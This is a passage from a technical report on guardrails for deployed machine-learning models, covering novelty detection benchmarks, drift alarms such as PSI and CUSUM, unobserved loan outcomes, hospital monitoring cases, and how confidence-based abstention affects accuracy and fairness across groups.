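This requires no examples of novel cases, which helps because no one has a representative sample of future ones. But the developer then knows only the rate of false alarms, not the share of novel cases that the alert will catch. Researchers estimate that share with collections of images chosen to be novel. They count familiar cases as positives, so their false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR@95, is the share of novel cases that pass without an alert when 95% of familiar cases do. This report calls it the miss rate.

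Suppose that 100 of the lender's 10,000 applications are novel, and that the alert catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Novel | Familiar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Of the 575 applications flagged, 80 (14%) are novel. Over 20 working days, reviewers would get about 29 flagged applications a day, including four novel ones. At half an hour each, checking them would take almost all of two reviewers' time, and the reviewers may well stop taking the alerts seriously. If only 10 applications were novel, about 508 would be flagged, of which 8 would be novel.

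The number of alerts is also a poor measure of the detector's quality. A detector that flagged 5% of applications at random would raise 500 alerts instead of 575, but only five would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, a detector that catches 80 novel applications could flag only 0.8% of familiar ones. Raising the existing detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more novel applications. If it then flagged 1% of familiar applications and caught 50 novel ones, 50 of its 149 alerts would be correct.

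### Benchmark results

An 80% catch rate is realistic for some kinds of novelty and far too optimistic for others. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on a network that correctly classified 91.5% of ImageNet photographs. The best detector for each collection, chosen in hindsight, missed 1.2% of unfamiliar plants, 16.9% of the images in NINCO and 18.8% of those in ImageNet-OOD. The makers of NINCO and ImageNet-OOD had checked every image to remove familiar objects.

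It was 65% for Rozumnyi and colleagues' own collection. They looked for labelling errors in ImageNet and found 655 photographs of things outside its thousand categories, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". Across eight networks, the lowest miss rate was 64.4%. At that rate, the lender's system would raise 531 alerts and catch 36 of the 100 novel applications. These photographs are probably harder to detect than most that a deployed system would get, because each had passed a human check as an example of a familiar category. But the novel applications that matter most to a lender may be the ones that look ordinary.

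Even people often can't tell what is novel. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators re-examine 2,597 photographs that earlier annotators had not assigned to any category. Using reverse image search and a language model, the new annotators found a familiar object in 962 and could not decide on a label for another 980.

Some newer models compare a photograph with written labels, so a developer can add labels for things outside the known categories and flag a photograph that matches those better than the known ones. In the same study, the best such model missed 71.8% of the novel photographs without extra labels, 51.3% when a language model had suggested about 20 close relatives of each known category, and 6% when the researchers supplied the correct names. The model's representation therefore contained most of the necessary information, but using it required knowing what the novel things would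 be.

No detector is best in every setting. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The kind of novel image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training method and detector accounted for another 21%, more than either did separately. SCALE, a detector that rescales internal values before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, but it was only about fifth out of 21. Many detectors did best, or nearly so, on the network with the original training method, probably because their inventors had developed them on it. Modern methods that made the network more accurate tended to make detection slightly worse.

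Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the ranking of detectors also depends on how the network represents its data. In convolutional networks trained from scratch, scores based on logits, such as energy, worked best when the novel images were close to the training data, and scores based on distances or angles became more competitive for images further from it. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors mostly measured how much of a representation was left over after reconstructing it from the main patterns in the training data.

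They then tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from eight measurements of its representation, without using any novel images. When they predicted from one convolutional network to another, the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the ideal choice by 55% to 80% less than any single fixed detector did. But the shortlist contained about 8 of the 22 candidates, so the developer would still have to choose among them. On 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same length.

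A detector poorly suited to its data can rank familiar cases as more unusual than real outliers. *SABRE* (2026) reports that detectors based on confidence did this on tissue images, with an AUROC below 0.5, while Mahalanobis distance remained reliable. A hospital that chose its detector from results on ordinary photographs could therefore end up with an alert that flags familiar tissue more readily than outliers. A lender could reduce the risk by leaving one known kind of applicant, such as the self-employed, out of training and checking whether the alert catches them, though success with one kind doesn't guarantee success with another.

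### The case against classifier-based alerts

Li and colleagues argue that improving the usual detectors can't solve the problem. Training encourages a classifier to represent only the differences between its own categories. A distance-based score therefore measures whether a case has an unusual representation, and a logit-based score measures whether the model is unsure which category to choose. Neither score is the probability that the case came from a different distribution, and a novel case can have an ordinary representation and be classified confidently.

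A network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then tested on pictures of dogs. It had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, so its representations of the two almost completely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance, used to score how unusual each picture was, had an AUROC of 0.537. A randomly chosen dog therefore scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen picture of an airplane, cat or truck only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

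A model can also have low confidence on familiar cases. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, and a network divides its probability among them, so its confidence in any one is low. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and three collections of novel images, the largest softmax probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

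To find out how well any detector could perform, the researchers built an oracle. They trained a linear classifier on the internal representations of four ImageNet networks to separate familiar from novel images, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder new images from the same collections. The researchers attribute these mistakes to familiar and novel images having representations that can't be told apart. A much larger model, pretrained on internet images, still had an error (1 − AUROC) of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

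The oracle also helped them explain why ordinary detectors do worse than they could. Most of the numbers in a representation are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty and add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the novel images, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

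Li and colleagues call the oracle's errors "irreducible", which slightly overstates their result. A linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, and the oracle used only the last layer before the logits, while some detectors also use earlier layers. The result about directions is more convincing, and it matches what Rozumnyi and colleagues later found with written labels, where the main obstacle was also not knowing what to look for.

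### Remedies that fall short

Li and colleagues tested six remedies. Adding a distance score to a confidence score helped on only some datasets, and it can't help when novel cases have the same representation as familiar ones. Larger models and more varied training data improved detection, but slowly.

Outlier exposure adds outliers to the training data and penalises the network if it doesn't spread its probability evenly over the known categories for each one. In a test with CIFAR-10, this improved detection for most collections of outliers, but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. It also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, such as blurred or noisy ones, because training had made its predictions less confident on images it could have classified correctly.

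A developer can add an "anything else" category for cases that fit none of the model's other categories. In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Epistemic uncertainty, measured for example with an ensemble, shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though the world contains as many novel things as before. Using it to detect unfamiliar cases is therefore less principled than it looks. In one experiment, more training data made this kind of detection worse.

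The last remedy is to model the familiar cases directly and flag those with a low probability density. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a case is novel = (density of x among novel cases ÷ density of x among familiar cases) × (share novel ÷ share familiar).

A model of familiar cases supplies only one of these quantities. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and novel values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although novel values are far more often near 2. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar values far below zero treats higher values as more unusual, and its AUROC is 0.92. A more accurate model of familiar cases therefore doesn't always detect novel ones better.

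All this rules out a detector that works for every kind of novelty, but alerts may still be useful where developers can anticipate what will go wrong. The low miss rate for unfamiliar plants is evidence that some kinds of novelty are easy to detect.

### Warnings of error instead of novelty

A deployer may not need to know whether a case is novel, because the harm to an applicant or patient comes from a wrong decision. A model can decide an unfamiliar case correctly and still get a familiar one wrong. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guérin and others, describe novelty as at best a rough proxy for error.

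In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Logit-based scores failed to flag at least 95% of the sentence pairs taken from a different source, a set of image captions. But those pairs call for the same three answers, so the model may have judged many of them correctly, and failing to flag those would have done no harm.

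Detecting errors and detecting novelty can require different scores. Krumpl and colleagues tested both kinds of detection across their 56 networks, and the table gives the average AUROCs. The GRAM detector compares statistics from many layers of the network.

| Score | Right vs wrong answers on familiar images | Novel images vs familiar ones classified correctly | Novel images vs familiar ones classified wrongly |
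|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detects novel images well but is no better than chance at finding misclassified familiar images. The largest softmax probability is good at finding these mistakes, so it often confuses them with novel images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that simple probability-based scores were best at catching errors on familiar images, for both types of network.

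In the loan example, ordinary mistakes are far more common than mistakes on novel applications. Suppose the model is wrong about 30 of the 100 novel applications, and that the alerts are unrelated to whether it is right. The 80 novel applications that the alert flags then include 24 mistakes, and the 495 false alarms include about 59 more, so reviewers would find roughly 83 mistakes in 575 applications. Raw scores between 0.10 and 0.50 contain 520 mistakes in 800 applications, so a lender with few reviewers should send them that band first.

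But the argument has limits. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the model learned, so every automatic answer is wrong. A system that warns of errors must therefore also flag these novel inputs, and the network that confidently classified dogs as trucks would have done neither. Testing error warnings also requires waiting for outcomes, whereas a lender can check immediately whether a flagged application is unusual.

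### One layer among several

Safety engineers don't expect any single detector to be reliable. According to Hodge and colleagues, the usual approach is to write a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. The argument doesn't apply outside those conditions, even if the system happens to work well there, so somebody has to know when the system leaves them. An OOD alert can help, but Hodge and colleagues warn against treating its accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious accidents. They recommend setting measurable targets for the detector and planning a response to its alerts, such as calling an operator or switching to a slower but safer mode. They also recommend monitoring sensors, inputs and outputs.

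Dario and colleagues tested three such layers on the runway software. Two are the checks on flight position and image properties described above. The third flags a picture if the network's internal values fall outside the ranges typical of correct detections in training. On 2,212 simulated pictures of new runways, the network got 20.2% wrong (calculated from their results) under a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway.

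| Check | Pictures rejected | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected pictures with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Together the checks caught about half the errors, but rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have caught 41%. Among the pictures that passed all three checks, the network was wrong 17.7% of the time. Only the check on internal values was clearly better than chance at catching errors. The position check has another justification, which is that nobody has shown that the software is safe outside the permitted ranges. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the system rejects too many good pictures for safety-critical use.

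The results were very different when the researchers damaged the pictures. Under the heaviest noise, the network got about 82% of them wrong. The check on image properties rejected every picture, while the check on internal values caught only 6% of the errors, perhaps because the noise had distorted those values too. In moderate fog, the network got 74% of the pictures right, but the check on image properties rejected 79% of them. A crude check on the input can therefore reject many cases the model would handle correctly in mild conditions, and still be the only check that works when the input is badly damaged. If a faulty update filled the lender's income column with postcodes, a simple range limit would be a safer defence than any score the model computed from them.

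## Alarms for a changing population, and the outcomes that are never seen

An OOD alert checks one application at a time, so it can miss a change in the population when every application looks ordinary. If twice as many applicants as last year have moderate debts and two late payments, each still resembles people in the training data, but the population is riskier. A drift alarm detects such a change across the whole stream of cases.

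### How a drift alarm works

The lender chooses a reference window of past cases, often the training data, and a current window of recent ones, such as last week's applications. It measures how much one feature or the model's score differs between the two windows, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set limit.

The most widely used measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The lender sorts the cases in each window into bands. With q for a band's share of the reference window and P for its share of the current window,

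PSI = sum over bands of (P − q) × ln(P ÷ q).

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

The table applies the formula to the recession described earlier, which doubles the default rate from 12% to 24% without changing the recorded characteristics of either defaulters or repayers.

| Raw score | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
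|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 70.0% | 62.8% | 0.0077 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.0006 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 0.0095 |
| Above 0.90 | 2.4% | 4.3% | 0.0115 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.0342 |

The PSI is 0.034, which counts as no substantial change even though twice as many applicants will default.

A much higher PSI can be harmless. In a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of customers with no credit card from another provider fell from 50% to 30%, and the share with one such card rose from 30% to 50%. The PSI for this feature was about 0.20. But customers had also made fewer recent credit enquiries, which lowered their risk, so the average probability of default fell only from 9.9% to 9.7%.

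The rule of thumb also doesn't adjust for the number of cases. In a window of 50 cases, a PSI with ten bands averages about 0.18 by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income data with 14 features, no drift and an alarm limit of 0.2. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two days with 200. The lender gets only 100 of its 500 daily applications from group B, so a daily PSI for that group might raise a false alarm almost every day.

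A two-sample test accounts for the number of cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two windows in the share of cases below any given value, then calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large. In the recession, the share of applicants with raw scores below 0.01 falls by 7.2 percentage points. With 10,000 applications in the reference window and 2,500 in the current one-week window, chance produces a gap of more than about 3 points only 5% of the time, so the test raises the alarm that the PSI missed.

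When windows are very large, the same test flags trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe 100,000 customers among whom the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. Chance would produce a gap this large only 0.15% of the time, but hardly any lender would rebuild a model because of it.

### Small changes that persist

CUSUM, the method behind the fairness monitor in the eight-dataset evaluation, can also track how many applications the model flags. The loan model normally flags 72 of the day's 500 applications, with a standard deviation of about 8. The lender keeps a running total S, which starts at zero:

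S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + today's flags − 72 − 4).

The 4 is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the lender raises an alarm when S reaches 40. If the default rate rises from 12% to 15%, but defaulters and repayers each look the same as before, the model flags about 80 applications a day. S then grows by about 4 a day and triggers the alarm after about 11 working days. An alarm based only on each day's count, with the same rate of false alarms, would take around 50 working days. In a stable population, S keeps falling back towards zero, and chance pushes it to 40 only about once in four years. This calculation ignores seasonal patterns, which would cause more false alarms.

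Among methods with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), although some alternatives are often faster. Developers still have to choose the limit at which it raises an alarm. *KAISEN* (2026) tested this choice on clinical risk models with artificially introduced faults. Raising the limit from 4 to 8 standard deviations lengthened the average time between false alarms from 10 monitoring windows to 52. But it also reduced the number of faults detected from 41 to 38 and increased the average delay from 1.46 windows to 2.87. A degraded model therefore scored about 3,400 patients before detection, instead of 1,800.

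### A hundred features every week

False alarms add up when each feature has its own drift test, just as they do when each column of a loan form has its own limit. If a team tests 100 features every week at a 5% significance level, about five will raise a false alarm each week when nothing has changed, or about 260 a year.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The lender then tests each feature at the 0.05% level and can expect one false alarm about every 20 weeks. However, the correction also delays the detection of real changes. If a feature has changed enough to move its weekly test result by 2.5 standard deviations, a test at the 5% level detects the change in about 70% of weeks, so the average wait is less than a week and a half. At the corrected level, the test detects it in only 16% of weeks, and the average wait is six weeks, or about 15,000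 applications.

Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it, so the simulation is poor evidence that the correction helps. A lender can also avoid most of the problem by testing only the model's score, but it would then miss changes that cancel out in the score, like those in credit cards and enquiries.

### When drift and harm come apart

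Even when a drift alarm is correct, the model may not have become worse. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) provides an early large example. The hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

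| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone would raise the share of patients with an alert, but the number of alerts also rose by 43%. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so many of the additional alerts may have been correct, but nurses would have had to respond to them whether or not they were.

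*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy as well as drift. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group, and a network that detects 14 kinds of abnormality. The drift test compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, using both the images and the network's outputs. It raised an alarm for the arrival of COVID-19, but late. The network's AUROC, averaged over the 14 abnormalities, stayed roughly level throughout.

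This is limited evidence that the drift was harmless. The network had no category for COVID-19, so its AUROC did not measure how well it handled the new disease. Software had also extracted the "true" labels from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected those too. In further experiments, Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images per window, which a small hospital might need months to collect, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images, it could not detect even a 50% increase in men.

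A change in the data can affect some patients much more than others. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues simulated deploying a model that predicts deaths within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, the drift test on the model's outputs found no shift. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. After those shifts, the AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases was 0.12 lower. Retraining the model whenever the drift test found a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic.

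An alarm on the inputs can't detect concept shift, in which only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccines existed. The model would greatly overestimate the risk of death for vaccinated patients, and if nobody recorded who was vaccinated, the patients' data could look the same as before.

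### What monitoring finds in practice

Reports from systems in daily use are still rare. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes what Mayo's monitoring has found since 2024. Two algorithms' weekly runs dropped to zero. One stopped running because staff had renamed a type of scan and the software no longer sent those scans to it, and the other because the technical infrastructure had changed.

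A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began to fail more often. Staff traced the failures to large images and thin slices, mostly from a new type of CT scanner. When the algorithm failed, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19. Counting runs and failures was enough to detect all three problems, though statistical tests helped explain the third. That is a good reason to set up such counts before anything more elaborate.

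In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried CUSUM charts on two commercial chest X-ray products, using 898 past images from a British hospital trust. Each chart compared how often a product reported one kind of finding with the rate expected from patients' age and sex. Four charts signalled a change, but each chart had a false-alarm probability of about 5%, so 80 stable charts would also produce four signals on average. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts. Monitoring data from a second trust were lost because the platform deleted them after 30 days. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

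### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes is the surest way to find out whether it has become worse, but a lender learns about repayment only from applicants it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that it also arises in bail decisions, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

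In the loan example, the lender approves 8,560 applicants, of whom 480 default. It never learns how many of the 1,440 it refuses would have defaulted. The model's true positive rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of them would have, to 75% (1,440 ÷ 1,920), if all of them would have. The table gives the ranges that fit the lender's records, then the ranges the lender would get from two remedies discussed below.

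| | True value | Approved loans only | After approving 5% of refusals at random | If refused applicants' odds are within a factor of 2 of the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 0–75% | 54–65% | 50–67% |
| False positive rate, group A | 6.7% | 0–12.5% | 4.9–8.4% | 4.5–8.7% |
| False positive rate, group B | 15% | 0–26% | 10–20% | 11–19% |

The lender can't tell from approved loans alone which group has the higher false positive rate. It therefore can't verify equalized odds or equal opportunity, or check whether scores above its threshold are calibrated.

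Evaluating a model only on approved applicants can give misleading results. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova tested this on consumer loans, using simulated outcomes for all applicants. Evaluation on funded loans alone understated the disparities between groups and made some models look better at ranking applicants than they were.

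Testing models only on cases with known outcomes can also favour the wrong model. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, compared three models on data from LendingClub, a US online lender. In 2012 it received 390,644 applications, but only 53,367 of them led to loans with known outcomes. Mansouri measured the average error among the worst 5% of each model's predictions. One model did best on the issued loans but worst once he estimated outcomes for the other applicants. Those estimates are uncertain because 180,903 applicants had credit scores below LendingClub's minimum, and none of them got a loan.

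### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes exploratory approvals of this kind. Approving 5% of refusals would mean 72 additional loans, of which about 36 would default. At three units per missed default and one per lost customer, this would raise the lender's costs of 2,160 units by 72. The 95% ranges in the table allow for chance and assume that half the sample in each group defaults.

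The objection is that the lender expects half the recipients of these loans to default, which leaves them with debts and damaged credit records. In other settings random checks harm nobody. For example, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could re-read a random selection of the X-rays that software clears without a human reader. This would take up radiologists' time, because missed disease is rare and they would have to re-read many X-rays to measure how often it occurs.

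Differences between reviewers provide evidence about outcomes that would otherwise go unseen, without extra approvals. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applications to a strict reviewer, who approves 80% of them, and a lenient one, who approves 90%. The default rate is 5% among the strict reviewer's approved applicants and 7% among the lenient reviewer's, or 4% and 6.3% of all the applications each reviewed. The additional 10% of applications that the lenient reviewer approves therefore account for the 2.3-point difference, so 23% of those applicants default.

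This calculation fails if the strict reviewer approves people whom the lenient one would refuse, or if one of them tends to get harder applications. It also gives no information about applicants whom every reviewer refuses, and it can't be used with a fully automatic rule, which leaves no differences between reviewers to compare. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, develop training methods from this idea, including one that works with a range of possible error rates when the data can't determine a single value. Their tests on real applications used 10,459 approved home loans with artificially hidden outcomes.

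A lender can also make an assumption about the people it refused, the simplest being that they would default as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) use this assumption to estimate a model's error in a new population before deployment. On intensive-care records, their estimates were more accurate than those of methods that corrected only for the new population or only for the missing outcomes. But the assumption is false if a loan officer refused people because of something unrecorded, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

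Mansouri replaces it with a limit on how far the odds of default may differ between refused and approved applicants with the same features. If the expected default rate is 50% and the odds may differ by a factor of 2, the true rate lies between a third and two thirds. The last column of the table gives the range calculated in this way from the model's estimate for refused applicants.

He tested the approach on issued loans whose outcomes he had hidden, with odds that differed by up to a factor of 3. Assuming no difference gave a verdict on all 120 comparisons between models, but 16 of those verdicts were wrong. For the 60 comparisons on the worst 5% of predictions, allowing a factor of 3 gave 37 correct verdicts and left 23 open. The weakness is that the lender has to choose the factor and can't tell from its records which one is right.

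If the missing outcomes exist somewhere, an organisation can look up the most informative ones. In the same tests, uncovering about 16% of hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the cases were selected using Mansouri's method, and 16% when they were selected at random. This could help a hospital whose former patients went elsewhere for treatment, but a loan that nobody made has no outcome to look up.

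### Outcomes that arrive late

Even for approved applicants, it takes time to learn who will default. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, so a lender can fully check a month's decisions only a year later. By then the loan model would have scored another 120,000 applications. A calibration monitor can compare outcomes with the scores as they come in. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) limits false alarms however long it runs, though it also raises an alarm when calibration improves.

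Decisions can also change the outcomes. If a doctor saves a patient who a model predicted would die, the record makes a correct warning look like a mistake. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which intensive-care models, once in use, could impair their own later performance and that of other models.

Several methods estimate accuracy before outcomes arrive. Importance weighting measures the model's accuracy on past cases, giving more weight to those that resemble current ones. Other methods estimate it from the model's confidence. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume that the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

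In the recession, the estimated default rate depends heavily on this assumption. The lender's average calibrated score rises from 12% to about 16%, so if the link between features and default is unchanged, the new default rate is 16%. Asiaee and Aryan's method assumes instead that defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. The model now flags 20.6% of applications, and the formula from the section on changing default rates gives (0.206 − 0.082) ÷ (0.60 − 0.082), or 24%. The scores alone can't show which estimate is right. The rate is 16% if the lender has merely attracted riskier customers, and 24% if hard times have made every kind of applicant more likely to default.

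*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead tracks disagreement between models on new cases. The method is meant to avoid alarms about harmless drift, but its guarantee also requires assumptions about how the population has changed.

A few true outcomes can replace some of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the model's predictions for all recent cases and corrects them with a small labelled sample:

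estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (outcome − prediction) in the sample.

If a representative sample of applicants defaulted 24% of the time when the model predicted 16%, the correction would add 8 points to the model's estimate. A hospital can get a representative sample by asking radiologists to read some recent scans. A lender would get its sample late, and only from people it had approved, so the correction might not hold for anyone it refused.

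## How the guardrails interfere with one another

Most of the tests described so far examined one guardrail at a time. In a working system, each guardrail changes which cases reach the next one, and all of them can send cases to the same reviewers. A confidence threshold that lowers the overall error rate can widen the gap in error rates between groups, and a fairness constraint that holds across all applications can fail among those the system decides automatically.

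### Accuracy by group as coverage falls

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measures how a confidence threshold affects accuracy in each group. It uses five datasets in which neural networks tend to rely on a misleading cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is associated with being a woman, so a network trained to recognise hair colour partly learns to recognise gender. Each combination of true answer and cue forms a group, such as blond men. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the system decides every case.

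| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Land or water in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Does the X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
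| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the system abstained more. But on CelebA, the more confident the network was about a photograph of a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Every group gained, but the gap between these two grew from 12 percentage points to 20. On the X-rays, the worst group was patients with fluid around the lung but no support device, who most need a correct answer because their condition may be undiagnosed and untreated.

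Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers at every threshold but abstains without regard to group. On all five datasets, the real system was less accurate than the hypothetical one for the worst-performing group.

### Why abstention can make a group worse off

The explanation uses what Jones and colleagues call the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. Confidence is rescaled so that zero means the model assigns two categories equal probability. A threshold of 1 removes every case with a margin between −1 and 1, so the accuracy of the remaining answers depends on how many cases lie above 1 and how many lie below −1.

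Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Coverage at a threshold of 1 | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

In the last group, the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, more abstention raises accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time and lowers it otherwise. The network was right about fewer than half of the blond men.

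The same paper also proves that the worst group can keep pace with the imaginary system only if enough of its cases have close to zero confidence. If the model errs four times as often in that group as elsewhere, the share of such cases must also be at least four times as large. The model would then have to decline to answer more of that group's cases at first, so equal accuracy and equal access to an automatic answer can conflict.

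They propose making accuracy more equal across groups before adding the threshold. They retrained the networks with group DRO, which minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest training error. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, roughly as fast as in the imaginary system, though small gaps remained on the bird photographs and the X-rays. The method needs group labels only during training.

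### Later evidence and attempts to control abstention by group

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in income data. Abstaining on the least confident 20% of cases raised a random forest's accuracy from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners it mistook for low earners fell for white men and rose for the other groups. The gap in this share between white men and black women widened to 40 percentage points.

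Lenders and colleagues therefore built a system that also abstains when a prediction looks discriminatory, even if the model is confident. It looks for subgroups that the model treats differently, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. It then compares each person in such a subgroup with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar other people in the training data. If high incomes are much more common among the white men, the system sends the case to a reviewer with an explanation. This halved the gap to 20 points, and accuracy was 80%.

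In one example, many of the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours than the woman, so a reviewer might keep the prediction of a low income. In another, the men matched the woman in both education and hours, and a reviewer might overturn the prediction. No reviewers took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether real ones would make this distinction.

Abstention does not replace a fairness constraint. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) used income data to compare abstention with group-specific decision thresholds that aimed at demographic parity.

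| | No guardrail | Abstention | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Error rate | 22% | 18% | 23% |
| Gap in share predicted to earn a high income | 18 points | 19 points | 3 points |
| Gap in precision | 6 points | 3 points | 24 points |

Abstention lowered the error rate but hardly changed the gap between groups. The group thresholds nearly closed that gap but widened the gap in precision, as expected from the conflict between fairness definitions. Across five classification datasets, abstaining sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the gap in predictions, much as random abstention did.

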